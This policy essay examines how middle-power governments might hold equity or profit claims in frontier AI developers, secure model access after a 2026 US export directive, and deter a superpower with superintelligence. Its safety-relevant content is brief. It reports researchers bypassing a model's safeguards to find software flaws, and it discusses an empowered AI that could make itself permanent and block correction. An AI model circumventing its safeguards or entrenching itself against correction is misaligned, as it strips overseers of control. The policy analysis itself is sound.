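A government that doubts a ban will succeed can try to get a stake in what the companies build, meaning an enforceable claim on an AI system or its proceeds. If superintelligence makes its developers enormously rich, a country with a stake would receive some of the money even if its own industries could no longer compete. Several governments already own shares in the leading developers, mostly as investments by state funds. But it is much less certain that those shares would still be worth anything to a foreign government after superintelligence arrived.

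### Four ways to hold a claim

The most direct way for a government to own shares in an AI company is to have its sovereign wealth fund, which invests the state's savings, join a private funding round. The fund receives new shares and sometimes information that the public doesn't get, but it may have to wait years before it can sell. The company can turn the fund down. In the United States, a federal committee reviews foreign investments for security risks, and the president can block an investment or order the buyer to sell.

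Once a company lists on a stock exchange, any fund can buy shares at the market price without asking the company. The fund receives part of any dividend and usually gets a vote, and it can sell the shares the same day. The company can't cancel the shares, though it can issue more. The company's home government can freeze the fund's shares or forbid their sale.

A state could instead sign a contract entitling it to part of a company's profits above a high threshold, such as 1% of annual profits over $100 billion. It could pay for the contract in cash, land, electricity or lower taxes. It would receive nothing until profits passed the threshold, which might never happen. The company could try to avoid paying by moving profits to a subsidiary that never signed, and a new law in its home country could override the contract.

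An international fund would hold shares or profit claims for many countries and pay each according to a formula. Rich members or the companies themselves would supply the assets, so poor countries could join for little or nothing. A host government that froze the fund's assets would offend every member at once, which gives the fund some protection. But donors could stop contributing, and members would probably fight over the formula.

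### What states own now

The public could first buy shares in Anthropic on 19 November 2026, when the company began trading on the Nasdaq. Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 a share, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). By 3 December the price had reached about $122 and the valuation nearly $2.2 trillion (ABC Bourse, 2026, *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%*).

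OpenAI is still private. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) gives OpenAI's latest valuation target as $1.25 trillion. Investors can buy into xAI only through its publicly listed owner, SpaceX, and into Google DeepMind only through Alphabet.

Abu Dhabi has spread its money more widely than any other public investor. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that Abu Dhabi's technology fund MGX has invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. MGX bought Anthropic shares in several private rounds, and Bloomberg reported that it bought more at the listing. At the end of the first day's trading, MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on its Anthropic shares. Anthropic was then worth just under $1.8 trillion, so MGX must have owned at least 1.1% of it.

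Singapore has invested in Anthropic through two state-owned companies, GIC and Temasek. GIC led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion, according to GIC (2026). In May it co-led another round, which Temasek joined. GIC is one of Anthropic's largest investors and plans to keep its shares, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic's largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026). Qatar's sovereign fund has taken part in three rounds, according to Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. The latest of these valued Anthropic at $965 billion, less than half the December figure.

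Norway's fund, worth roughly $2 trillion, could not join most of these rounds because its rules restrict it almost entirely to listed companies. It owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, including shares in Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%. If Norway owns 1% of Amazon and 1% of Alphabet, it indirectly owns 0.28% of Anthropic, worth about $6 billion. The fund follows a broad share index, so it will probably also buy Anthropic shares directly once the index includes them.

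### The cost and yield of 1%

One percent of Anthropic would cost about $22 billion at the 3 December price, up from $15 billion at the offer price two weeks earlier. For a country of 50 million people, $22 billion is $440 per citizen.

The yearly return depends on profits that Anthropic does not yet make. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) puts its sales in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.95 billion, up 1,127% in a year. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it made an operating loss. In an ordinary success, the company might sell $200 billion a year, three times the current rate, and keep a quarter of that as profit. In the very high scenario, it earns $5 trillion a year, which is about 4% of today's world output and far more than any company has earned.

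| | Ordinary success | Very high profits |
|---|---|---|
| Company's yearly profit | $50 billion | $5 trillion |
| Part belonging to a 1% owner | $500 million | $50 billion |
| Yearly yield on $22 billion | 2.3% | 227% |
| Per citizen | $10 | $1,000 |
| Per citizen after heavy dilution | $4.40 | $440 |

In the ordinary case, a government that borrowed the $22 billion at 4% would pay $880 million a year in interest and earn only $500 million. In the very high case, it would recover the $22 billion in less than six months. The shares therefore work like insurance, with a modest loss in most futures and a large payment in the one where the country's workers might need it.

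A government that owns shares might not receive its part of the profits as cash. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's filing for investors, includes the heading "There Will Be No Dividends". The profits would still belong to the shareholders, but a government that wanted to pay pensions with them would have to sell shares, which would leave it owning less of the company.

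Dilution, the last row of the table, happens when a company issues new shares and the existing ones become a smaller part of the total. Anthropic issued about 1.42 billion new shares in November, including those it sold privately to suppliers such as Nvidia, bringing the total to about 18 billion. An investor who owned 1% beforehand and bought nothing owned 0.92% afterwards. Staying at 1% would have cost another $1.2 billion. Dilution isn't a loss in itself, because Anthropic received cash for the new shares. But ten issues of that size would shrink a 1% stake to 0.44%, and AI companies need a lot of money. Zinner puts Anthropic's long-term commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing.

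### Including countries that cannot buy

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) under a host government's safety rules, while investors around the world, including foreign governments, own the shares. The host would have to reduce the risk that anyone expropriates the shares, and the companies would need stronger corporate governance. States could add international agreements where desirable and feasible.

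Bostrom's plan relies on property law, which courts have tested for centuries, whereas most rival plans need a new institution, such as a government-run project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He calls the present situation "an imperfect and partial approximation" of his model, and says he offers the model for comparison with other options, not out of great conviction. It appeals to middle powers because they can start buying shares on any day the stock market is open.

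The model helps poor countries much less. Anyone with $122 can buy one share, but 1% of Anthropic costs about a sixth of Kenya's yearly output. Help for Kenya would have to come from the additional agreements. A development bank could lend governments the money, but the governments would still owe it if the share price collapsed. Rich countries could also buy shares and give them to poor ones, though their own voters might object.

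Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the Windfall Clause in 2020, which doesn't require anyone to buy shares. Under the clause, an AI developer would promise to give away part of any profits that were huge compared with the world economy. Companies might accept it early, because the promise costs them almost nothing while such profits look unlikely. In the proposal's illustrative schedule, a company gives away 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that.

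With world output at $117 trillion, a company earning $50 billion would owe nothing under the clause. A company earning $5 trillion would owe about $777 billion, or $94 for each person on Earth if divided equally. A country of 50 million people would then get $4.7 billion a year without having paid anything, compared with $50 billion for an owner of 1% of the company. But the clause does not require the money to go to governments, so a company could choose to fund its own charities instead.

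OpenAI's history suggests that such promises may not last. From 2019 it capped what its investors could earn, with a limit of 100 times their investment for the first investors, and promised any profit above the caps to a non-profit. In October 2025 it abolished the caps and instead gave the non-profit about 26% of the company's shares. Those shares may become valuable, but OpenAI changed its promise before the very large profits arrived, and no foreign government had a right to object.

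Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* takes a third approach, in which several countries jointly own the project. The project would have a legal or practical monopoly on developing AGI, with rules to stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. The paper's preferred model is Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States founded with other countries in 1964. Comsat, an American company, held about 61% of Intelsat at first. Under later rules, each member's investment share depended on how much it used the satellites and could be as low as 0.05%, so poor countries could join cheaply and buy the same service as everyone else.

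The United States had a practical reason to share Intelsat, because an international call needs a ground station at each end. An AGI developer needs foreign chips and customers, but not a partner in every country. The monopoly would also require Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to stop their most valuable work or hand it over, and governments that had just bought shares in them would want compensation.

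*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), by Claire Dennis and colleagues, distinguishes three things that rich countries could share: inputs such as computing power, access to AI systems, and the money the systems earn. A health ministry without computers or trained staff may get more from money, which it can spend on nurses. But the country would then depend on a decision made abroad each year.

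So far, the companies and politicians who talk about sharing have mostly meant sharing with Americans. In October 2026 Anthropic committed a 5% stake to a public benefit fund, and Elon Musk promised a SpaceX share to every child in America, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* (Hornstein) describes proposals for a sovereign fund that would give the American public a stake in AI. Anthropic's 5% was worth about $110 billion in early December, enough for a single payment of $13 to each person in the world. Governments that want some of the fund's money spent abroad should ask now, while the fund is still choosing its priorities.

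### Control, seizure and missing profits

Shares in a frontier developer give their owner very little say over it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives the co-founders 50.1% of the vote on general matters. A separate trust elects most of the board. Zinner reports that the general vote decides three of the seven seats, so the founders can fill those three even if every other shareholder votes against them. Amazon and Google hold shares with no general vote.

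A government that wants influence should therefore secure it by contract. AMD, a chip company, agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock in stages, as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. A sovereign fund could also invest in stages, for example after independent safety tests or in return for guaranteed access to models. But this works only while the company needs that investor, and Bloomberg reported that investors ordered nearly seven times as many Anthropic shares as were on offer.

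Seizure is a more serious danger, and Norway has already experienced something close to it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Norway decided to sell its fund's Russian shares, which had been worth about $3 billion. Russia stopped foreigners from selling, and the shares became practically worthless. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves. Norway is an American ally, so it is much safer than Russia was, but its American shares are electronic records that a government can block within hours.

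The US government could also take the income from the shares without taking the shares themselves. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill to raise taxes on investors, including sovereign funds, from countries whose taxes it considered unfair to American firms. Congress dropped the measure after a deal with other G7 countries. Gulf funds face a further political risk because of how their governments treat dissent. In *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, Biddle (2026) attacks Anthropic for accepting Abu Dhabi as a part-owner, and a future Congress could use the same argument to force a sale.

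Defenders of broad ownership reply that a government that seizes foreign shares frightens other investors and invites retaliation against its own citizens' property abroad. American pension funds would also lose money if the share price fell. This is a good reply in ordinary circumstances, but it is weak for a country that has gained a decisive strategic advantage, because that country would no longer need foreign capital or fear retaliation. Guarantees of access suffer from the same commitment problem.

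The profits may also go to someone else. If customers keep most of AI's value, as Forethought thinks they may, shareholders will get little, though the country's own hospitals and businesses will benefit, which partly makes up for the poor returns. Suppliers can take a large part too. Anthropic made a loss in a quarter of record sales because of its computing bill. A fund can partly protect itself by owning shares in rival developers, as MGX does, and in the companies that make chips and run data centres. Norway's habit of buying small stakes in a wide range of companies looks sensible here.

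Chinese developers are harder to include. Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, but buyers own shares in a Cayman Islands holding company that controls some of the Chinese businesses only through contracts. DeepSeek is private. A fund that owned only American companies would have no claim on the profits if a Chinese developer built superintelligence first.

### Can an owner ask for a ban?

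The United Arab Emirates, Singapore and Norway all signed the September 2026 call for control of frontier AI, and all three have public money in the companies it addresses. These investments do not yet conflict with their position, because the call is for testing and not for a halt. A ban on superintelligence would conflict with them. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that its core business plan is recursive self-improvement, which is what campaigners most want governments to stop.

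If news of a ban halved Anthropic's value, a country that owned 1% would lose $11 billion in a day. The finance minister could calculate that loss immediately, but nobody could measure the disaster the ban might have prevented. Norway has already shown how this pressure works. In November 2025 its parliament suspended the ethical rules for excluding companies from its fund. The government feared the rules would force the fund to sell Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet over their business with Israel.

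One reply is that an investor with very broad holdings has reasons to want caution. Norway's fund owns part of nearly every listed company, so it would lose far more from an AI disaster than it could gain from Anthropic. It would also lose if one developer grew rich by ruining the others. This argument doesn't apply to MGX, which has concentrated its money in AI.

Another reply is that shared ownership makes a race less tempting. The model of two racing states by Roussel and colleagues gives this some support. If each superpower in their evenly matched contest had a right to 20% of the other's winnings, a safe winner would keep 0.8 and the loser would receive 0.2. A joint pause would then become stable once the harm from losing control reached about 0.75, rather than 1.6. But shares transfer only money, and much of what the winner would gain is power. The United States would also have to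 let China own a fifth of its AI industry. A Norwegian or Singaporean holding would not change the contest between the two.

A middle power that wants both a stake in AI companies and a ban on superintelligence should prefer a contractual claim on very large future profits to tradable shares. A pause would delay those profits but leave the claim intact, and the claim would have no market price to fall when ministers announced their support. It would also help to separate investment decisions from AI policy by barring the fund's managers from lobbying on that policy, and to publish the fund's holdings so that voters could see what their government stood to lose.

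## Guaranteed access to frontier models and how to make it last

Many governments care more about being able to use an AI company's models than about owning part of the company. A hospital, bank or army that relies on a model needs it every day, and a dividend would not replace it. In June 2026 America's allies learned how quickly they could lose access and how little their supplier could do to prevent it.

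### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend software against hackers. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no quick way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models kept working.

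The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but it also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases.

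On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. In return, Anthropic agreed to find and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick said he could reimpose the restrictions. Anthropic's foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5.

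The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department often sends such letters to stop chip sales to particular buyers in China, but that an order covering every foreigner was unprecedented. The law firm Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds for the order in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations also let the department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

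Both grounds are open to challenge. The department said in three official opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. A bill before Congress would give it authority over remote access, which suggests it lacked that authority in June. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. But the department cut off access worldwide in one evening, and an ally could hardly count on a court to restore it within weeks.

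### How allied governments reacted

After weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, but the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that Brussels had to negotiate with the White House to get it back. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one. American officials indicated that any relaxation of the ban would probably apply globally, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. Britain's close military and intelligence ties with the United States did not get it Fable 5 any earlier than anyone else.

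G7 leaders, meeting in France that week, discussed a scheme that would let "trusted partners", either countries or companies, use the strongest American models for cyberdefence (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if it might stop working at any moment. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's digital chief, said Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*). Macron and Virkkunen both appealed to American self-interest without making threats.

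Observers disagreed about what the shutdown meant. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called it a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that it was a disputed safety measure and not an attempt to cut Europe off, since Americans lost the models too. It adds that the measure targeted foreigners mainly because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. IAPP is probably right about the motive, but a ministry planning its cyberdefence can take little comfort from that, because the next safety scare could have the same result.

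Washington kept control over access after June. In July it was still deciding which NATO allies could use the models best suited to hacking, according to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes uncertainty about the US government's "trusted partner" programme, which gives selected companies the most advanced models before the public gets them.

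Britain then had a second dispute, over safety testing. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported on 25 September that the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the institute tested them, "because they're American companies". The White House had dropped the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Both restrictions lasted only weeks, so allies have lost little so far, but they have no agreement that would prevent another.

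### A plan for equal access

Much of Forethought's advice to middle powers comes from *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, a plan by Tom Davidson, one of its researchers. Davidson expects American companies to build superintelligence on American soil, and thinks the United States might then produce 99% of world GDP. Under his plan, middle powers would first keep as much economic and military leverage as they can, mainly by securing access to frontier models. They would then use that leverage to make sure that any superintelligence refuses to help the United States or China crush them. He thinks success at either stage would be enough.

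Davidson uses "access" to mean the same commercial terms that American companies get, and comparable access for allied armed forces. An agreement would also have to cover timing. According to Sobhan, an executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the US government up to 30 days with their strongest models before trusted partners get them. A 30-day wait leaves an ally with a model about 6% weaker than the American government's if AI capability doubles every year, but only half as capable if automated research cuts the doubling time to a month.

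To get these terms, middle powers would host data centres, use American AI heavily, buy shares in its developers and support American foreign policy. They would also keep the option of supplying China instead. The offers should appeal to the companies, which want customers and electricity. Washington might accept them because it needs allied help to stay ahead of China.

### Would access be enough?

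Davidson hopes that access alone could keep middle powers economically important indefinitely. His argument has two premises:

1. AI companies will capture only a minority of the economic value that AI creates. The rest will go to those who supply the other inputs, such as factories, physical labour and expert knowledge.
2. Most of the value will arise outside the United States, because most of those other inputs are there.

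He concludes that a significant part of the gains would go to people and companies outside the United States, but this doesn't quite follow. If AI companies fail to capture 60% of the value, and 60% of the value arises abroad, as little as 20% could stay with people and companies abroad, because foreign customers might pay developers the most. The conclusion is much safer if developers charge similar prices everywhere.

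The premise about AI companies is plausible while several of them compete to sell similar models. It becomes weaker if one developer automates its research and leaves the others behind, because that developer could then raise its prices. Some of the other inputs may also lose their value, since AI companies are trying to reproduce expert knowledge and robots could do much of the physical labour.

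The premise about location is true today, since the United States produces only about a quarter of the world's output. But "outside the United States" includes China, which Brookings reports installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and had about 2 million in operation, roughly 4.5 times as many as Japan. The United States could also build more factories at home, especially if AI made them cheaper to design and run.

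Suppose AI adds $10 trillion a year to the world economy, AI companies keep 20% of it, and countries share the remaining $8 trillion in proportion to their useful industry. If the United States and China each have 30% of that industry, everyone else gets $3.2 trillion. If the AI companies keep 70% instead, everyone else gets $1.2 trillion. Either sum would make middle powers richer than they are now, but it wouldn't protect them from a state with a decisive strategic advantage, which could take the money or the factories. The argument is therefore a good reason to seek access during the next few years, but a weak reason to rely on access alone.

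### What hosting and heavy use can buy

Davidson thinks data centres on allied soil would benefit both sides, since the host would get guaranteed access to frontier models and the developer would have a stronger position against its own government. He recalls that the US government threatened to destroy Anthropic when the company refused to let the government use its models for mass surveillance. The United States already supports such projects abroad, and Chatham House mentions those in the United Arab Emirates and Norway.

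Hosting Fable 5 in a Norwegian data centre would not have kept it available in Norway in June. As Mayer Brown explains, Anthropic needed a licence to export the model from the United States, re-export it or transfer it within a foreign country. The company would therefore have had to switch off a Norwegian hospital's access even if the model ran in a data centre nearby. The host country could seize the data centre, but the company could delete the model remotely or withhold the keys needed to decrypt it.

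The host would still have the chips if access stopped, and planning ahead would let it make better use of them. For example, a contract could transfer ownership of the chips to the host if access stopped for more than 60 days. The host could then run other models on them, and the developer would lose expensive equipment. That would give the developer a strong reason to lobby Washington, though the United States as a whole would lose little unless allies hosted a large share of its computing power.

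Developers lose more by cutting off a country that uses their models heavily. But the US government made the decision in June, and it went ahead even though Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users. A cutoff also does more harm to customers who depend on the models. Jonas Geiping, a researcher at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, warned in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* that losing AI during a diplomatic conflict could seriously damage Europe's economy if its businesses could no longer work without it.

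Foreign users may have regained Fable 5 quickly because Americans had lost it too. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, American customers would have kept the model, and fewer voters and businesses would have pressed the government to back down. Developers will probably build better checks so that they can comply with the next order without cutting off all their customers, which will make allies easier to exclude.

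Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute, also quoted by The Decoder, thinks Europe should secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. The threats are essential because a contract with Anthropic doesn't bind the US Commerce Department. An agreement between governments would be better, but presidents have often withdrawn from such agreements.

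### Why the promise may not last

Davidson worries that even if the United States promised lasting access in return for chips, it might change its mind once it has superintelligence, because it might no longer need its allies. This is a commitment problem: a promise is hard to trust when its maker will later be strong enough to break it without consequences.

A two-period example shows how the problem arises. In the first period the superpower needs allied chips, and in the second it may have ASI. All the payoffs are invented:

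| What happens | Superpower, period 1 | Superpower, period 2 | Superpower's total | Allies' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allies refuse to supply chips | 0 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Superpower breaks its promise at once | 15 | 20 | 35 | 5 |
| Superpower keeps its promise throughout | 10 | 60 | 70 | 50 |
| Superpower keeps its promise until it has ASI | 10 | 100 | 110 | −20 |

The superpower would gain 5 by withholding its models in the first period, but the allies would then stop supplying chips and it would probably not get ASI in the second. It therefore keeps its promise at first. Once it has ASI, it no longer needs the chips. Sharing is worth 60 to it and keeping the ASI to itself is worth 100, so it breaks its promise.

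Allies who foresee this will refuse to supply chips, because a total of 10 is better than −20. The superpower then gets 20 instead of the 70 it could have had from a deal that both sides trusted. It would therefore benefit from a binding limit on its own actions, which is the best reason to think it might accept one.

A penalty that still works in the second period could do this. If the penalty is 50, a superpower that breaks its promise gets 100 − 50 = 50 in that period, which is less than the 60 it gets from sharing. It therefore keeps its promise, and the allies can safely supply the chips. Any penalty above 40 is enough.

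The penalty also has to be likely to work. A loss of 80 would deter the superpower only if the chance of imposing it were more than one-half, since 80 × 0.5 = 40, which is what the superpower would gain by breaking its promise. An ASI could reduce that chance by defending its data centres or finding substitutes for whatever the allies withhold. If exclusive control were worth 200 instead of 100, the superpower would gain 140 by breaking its promise, and even a guaranteed loss of 80 would not deter it.

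Britain and France have nuclear weapons, and Davidson advises middle powers that can retaliate after a nuclear attack to keep that ability as leverage. It might deter an invasion, at least until an ASI designed good enough missile defences. But no one would believe that a British prime minister would start a nuclear war over losing access to an AI model, so allies would need a penalty they could plausibly use.

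### Kill switches on data centres

In June some European lawmakers used the term "kill switch" for Washington's power to cut off their access. Davidson suggests a kill switch for allies, who could disable or destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access. He credits the idea to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and expects it to become realistic only once governments understand what superintelligence would mean for them.

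For the switch, allies might install explosives in the data centres or aim missiles at them, but a gentler design would use the chips themselves. Each chip would need a new code every month to keep working, issued by the allies that helped make it. If the allies stopped issuing codes, the data centres would shut down, but could restart once the dispute was over.

Five allies might each hold a key, with any three able to stop the codes. If each ally has an independent 80% chance of resisting American pressure, the chance that at least three will resist is about 94%. Requiring all five would reduce that chance to 33%. A single key would be simpler, but one bribed official or stolen password could then shut down a large part of the American economy.

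Verification would be difficult. Inspectors could test chips in the data centres they knew about, but they would also have to be sure that the United States had no others. A secret data centre without the switch might be enough to run the most important system. Allies would need regular inspections and good intelligence on chip sales and electricity use, much as they would to enforce a ban.

The United States could also reverse the arrangement by building chip factories at home and gradually replacing the locked chips, or by using an ASI to find a flaw in the lock. The penalty might therefore last only one generation of hardware. Allies would see the replacement under way if their inspections worked, but they would have to decide whether to act before anyone had broken a promise.

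The June directive shows how hard that decision could be. The United States withdrew access without warning, which would have met the obvious condition for using the switch. But the cause was a dispute over one model's safeguards, and access returned in less than three weeks. Destroying data centres on 13 June would have been a catastrophic mistake and would have destroyed the computers that ran the allies' own services.

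A waiting period would prevent such mistakes, but 30 days could be too long if AI capability were doubling every month. An automatic switch would remove the temptation to back down but add a risk of accidents. Even a 1% chance of a false alarm each year comes to almost 10% over a decade. If allies ever get a kill switch, they should choose one they can undo, because a strike on American soil could start a war, whereas missing codes might lead only to a very tense negotiation.

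### Data centres within reach

Another way to create a penalty is to put the data centres somewhere easy to attack, and Davidson gives space as an example. Telescopes can track satellites, and a large data centre in orbit would need enormous solar panels, so other states could estimate how much computing power was there. They could not tell from this how much remained on the ground.

Few middle powers could carry out an attack in space. Only the United States, Russia, China and India have destroyed satellites in tests. China's 2007 test left more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track, so an attack on a group of orbiting data centres could damage every country's satellites, including the attacker's. The United States could also move the computing back to Earth, though it would need years to build replacement data centres.

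Allied territory is a better place for a data centre, because the host could send police and electricians to disconnect it, without a missile strike on an ally, and reconnect it if the dispute ended. Inspection would also be easier, since the host could watch the building and its power supply every day.

The penalty would be serious only if allies hosted much of the computing capacity behind American frontier AI, and Washington could prevent that by limiting exports of advanced chips. The hosts would also risk attacks like those on Amazon's sites in the United Arab Emirates.

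### A superintelligence that refuses to attack

If the United States still seems to be heading for total dominance, Davidson wants middle powers to ask it to pause development and, if it won't, to demand that it design any superintelligence to refuse to help crush them. At a minimum, the system would never attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. A broader version would also require continued sharing of frontier AI. In the two-period example, this would make the promise impossible to break, rather than punish a breach.

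The minimum version would not have prevented the June shutdown, because withholding a service is not an attack. It would also need definitions that governments have argued over for centuries. The system would have to decide whether spying, sanctions or a cyberattack on a hostile military base interfered with another country's sovereignty, and what to do if two protected countries went to war with each other.

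Davidson argues that the United States might lose little by making the promise. It could still grow as rich as it liked and protect its own security. It would give up the ability to seize control of other countries, which he thinks is not one of its important goals, and gain their cooperation in return.

Davidson also sees a much darker possibility, that Americans would have to give an AI lasting military and political power to make a US promise binding. Otherwise, the United States could get round the promise by retraining the system, switching it off, building a stronger one, changing the law or bombing the data centres. He accepts that handing over such power might be deeply unpopular with Americans and seem insane to them.

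Foreign inspectors might be able to check how developers trained the system, but they would also have to be confident that no combination of people and other AI systems could overpower it. Davidson compares this judgement to predicting "who would win this civil war".

Today's models are a long way from meeting this standard. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show that a developer can offer the same underlying model with strong or weaker safeguards, so a promise about one version is little evidence about another. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to build safeguards that nobody can bypass. A government with its own copy of a model would have more ways to remove them than an ordinary user has.

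American policy has also moved the other way. Chatham House reports that a national security directive of 5 June ordered agencies to drop AI suppliers that restrict how officials use their products. The administration is therefore unlikely to accept restrictions from Canada either.

Middle powers can start with smaller requests. Davidson suggests that they ask to see the written rules for the powerful models the US government uses, and argue that military AI should obey international law. The US could easily reverse either concession, and allies could not be sure that a published rule governed a classified system. Even so, these concessions would give allies an early view of what the US wanted its models to do.

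He expects a real transfer of power to happen gradually, with no obvious point after which people could no longer reverse it. A later version of the plan would limit the promise to two years, to protect middle powers while their chips regained importance. One reader of Davidson's original post doubts that a temporary transfer requires less trust than a permanent one, because an AI with that much power could make itself permanent. The reader also thinks a transfer early enough to reassure middle powers would probably be reckless. If the system had a dangerous flaw, the protections against American interference would also stop anyone from correcting it.

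### The case against stronger middle powers

Even if these measures worked, stronger middle powers might not make the world safer. Davidson, who lives in Britain and admits to bias, lists several dangers. If more states were powerful, there could be more wars, and more governments could come under pressure to race or to hand decisions to AI they can't control. Defending against biological weapons might be harder if more countries had the means to make them. Warning governments about superintelligence could also persuade them to invest in it and bring it sooner.

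On the other side, he argues that a world dominated by one country would depend entirely on that country's political system. If American democracy failed, no one else would be strong enough to resist. Strong allies would want the United States to remain a democracy with several competing AI companies, and they might be able to press both superpowers to slow down.

The danger from weapons depends on how middle powers become stronger. A country that rents a model through the developer's servers is bound by the developer's safeguards, whereas a country with its own frontier model can remove its safeguards. Access therefore spreads dangerous abilities less than a dozen national projects would, unless allied armies insist on versions with fewer restrictions. The comparable military access that Davidson wants could require such versions.

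Some readers of Davidson's post object to the whole approach. One fears that encouraging middle powers to play the United States and China against each other would cause chaos when governments most needed to cooperate. Another thinks middle powers should fight for a long ban, for the world's sake and their own. Davidson regards a pause as a stopgap because he expects someone to build superintelligence eventually. He also thinks the United States may refuse to pause if it sees little risk of losing control. A middle power that considers that risk high has much less reason to supply the chips, whatever access it gets in return.

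## Siding with a superpower or keeping a fallback

Most governments buy American AI, sign American declarations about supply chains, use free Chinese models where those are good enough, and fund some research at home. Few are planning embargoes or kill switches. Chatham House describes four pathways for a middle power: specialising in one part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, sharing resources with similar countries, or hedging among several suppliers. The Netherlands and South Korea specialised, which is how they came to hold chokepoints. Countries without a chokepoint are left with the other three pathways, and many are trying a little of each.

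### What Pax Silica members give and get

Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and models. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its declaration at the launch in December 2025, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF. Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands were among those that signed at a Washington summit in June 2026, according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026), and the European Union joined the same month. Brookings counts 24 signatories and ITIF counts 25, perhaps because ITIF includes the United States.

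The *Pax Silica Declaration* is about a page long and creates no legal duties. Its signatories intend to cooperate on screening investments, protecting sensitive technology and countering unfair trade practices such as dumping. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*, a Reuters report from August 2026, Washington wants to go further by pushing partners towards joint projects and export controls, and making them less reliant on adversaries for minerals, chips and AI models.

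In return, members get access to shared investment opportunities, as Stanciuc reported that month, and some help against Chinese pressure. The signatories also promise that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the whole range of AI, which commits them only to try. Britain was one of the first seven signatories, but six months later the June 2026 directive cut it off from Anthropic's best models along with everyone else. Congress has not dropped the MATCH Act, even though the Netherlands is a member.

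American funding is small so far. In March the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, about what the five biggest American technology investors together will spend every three hours this year. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of that Congress had approved or the department had spent. The department also offered up to $50 million for a system to check sensitive cargo, starting in Panama.

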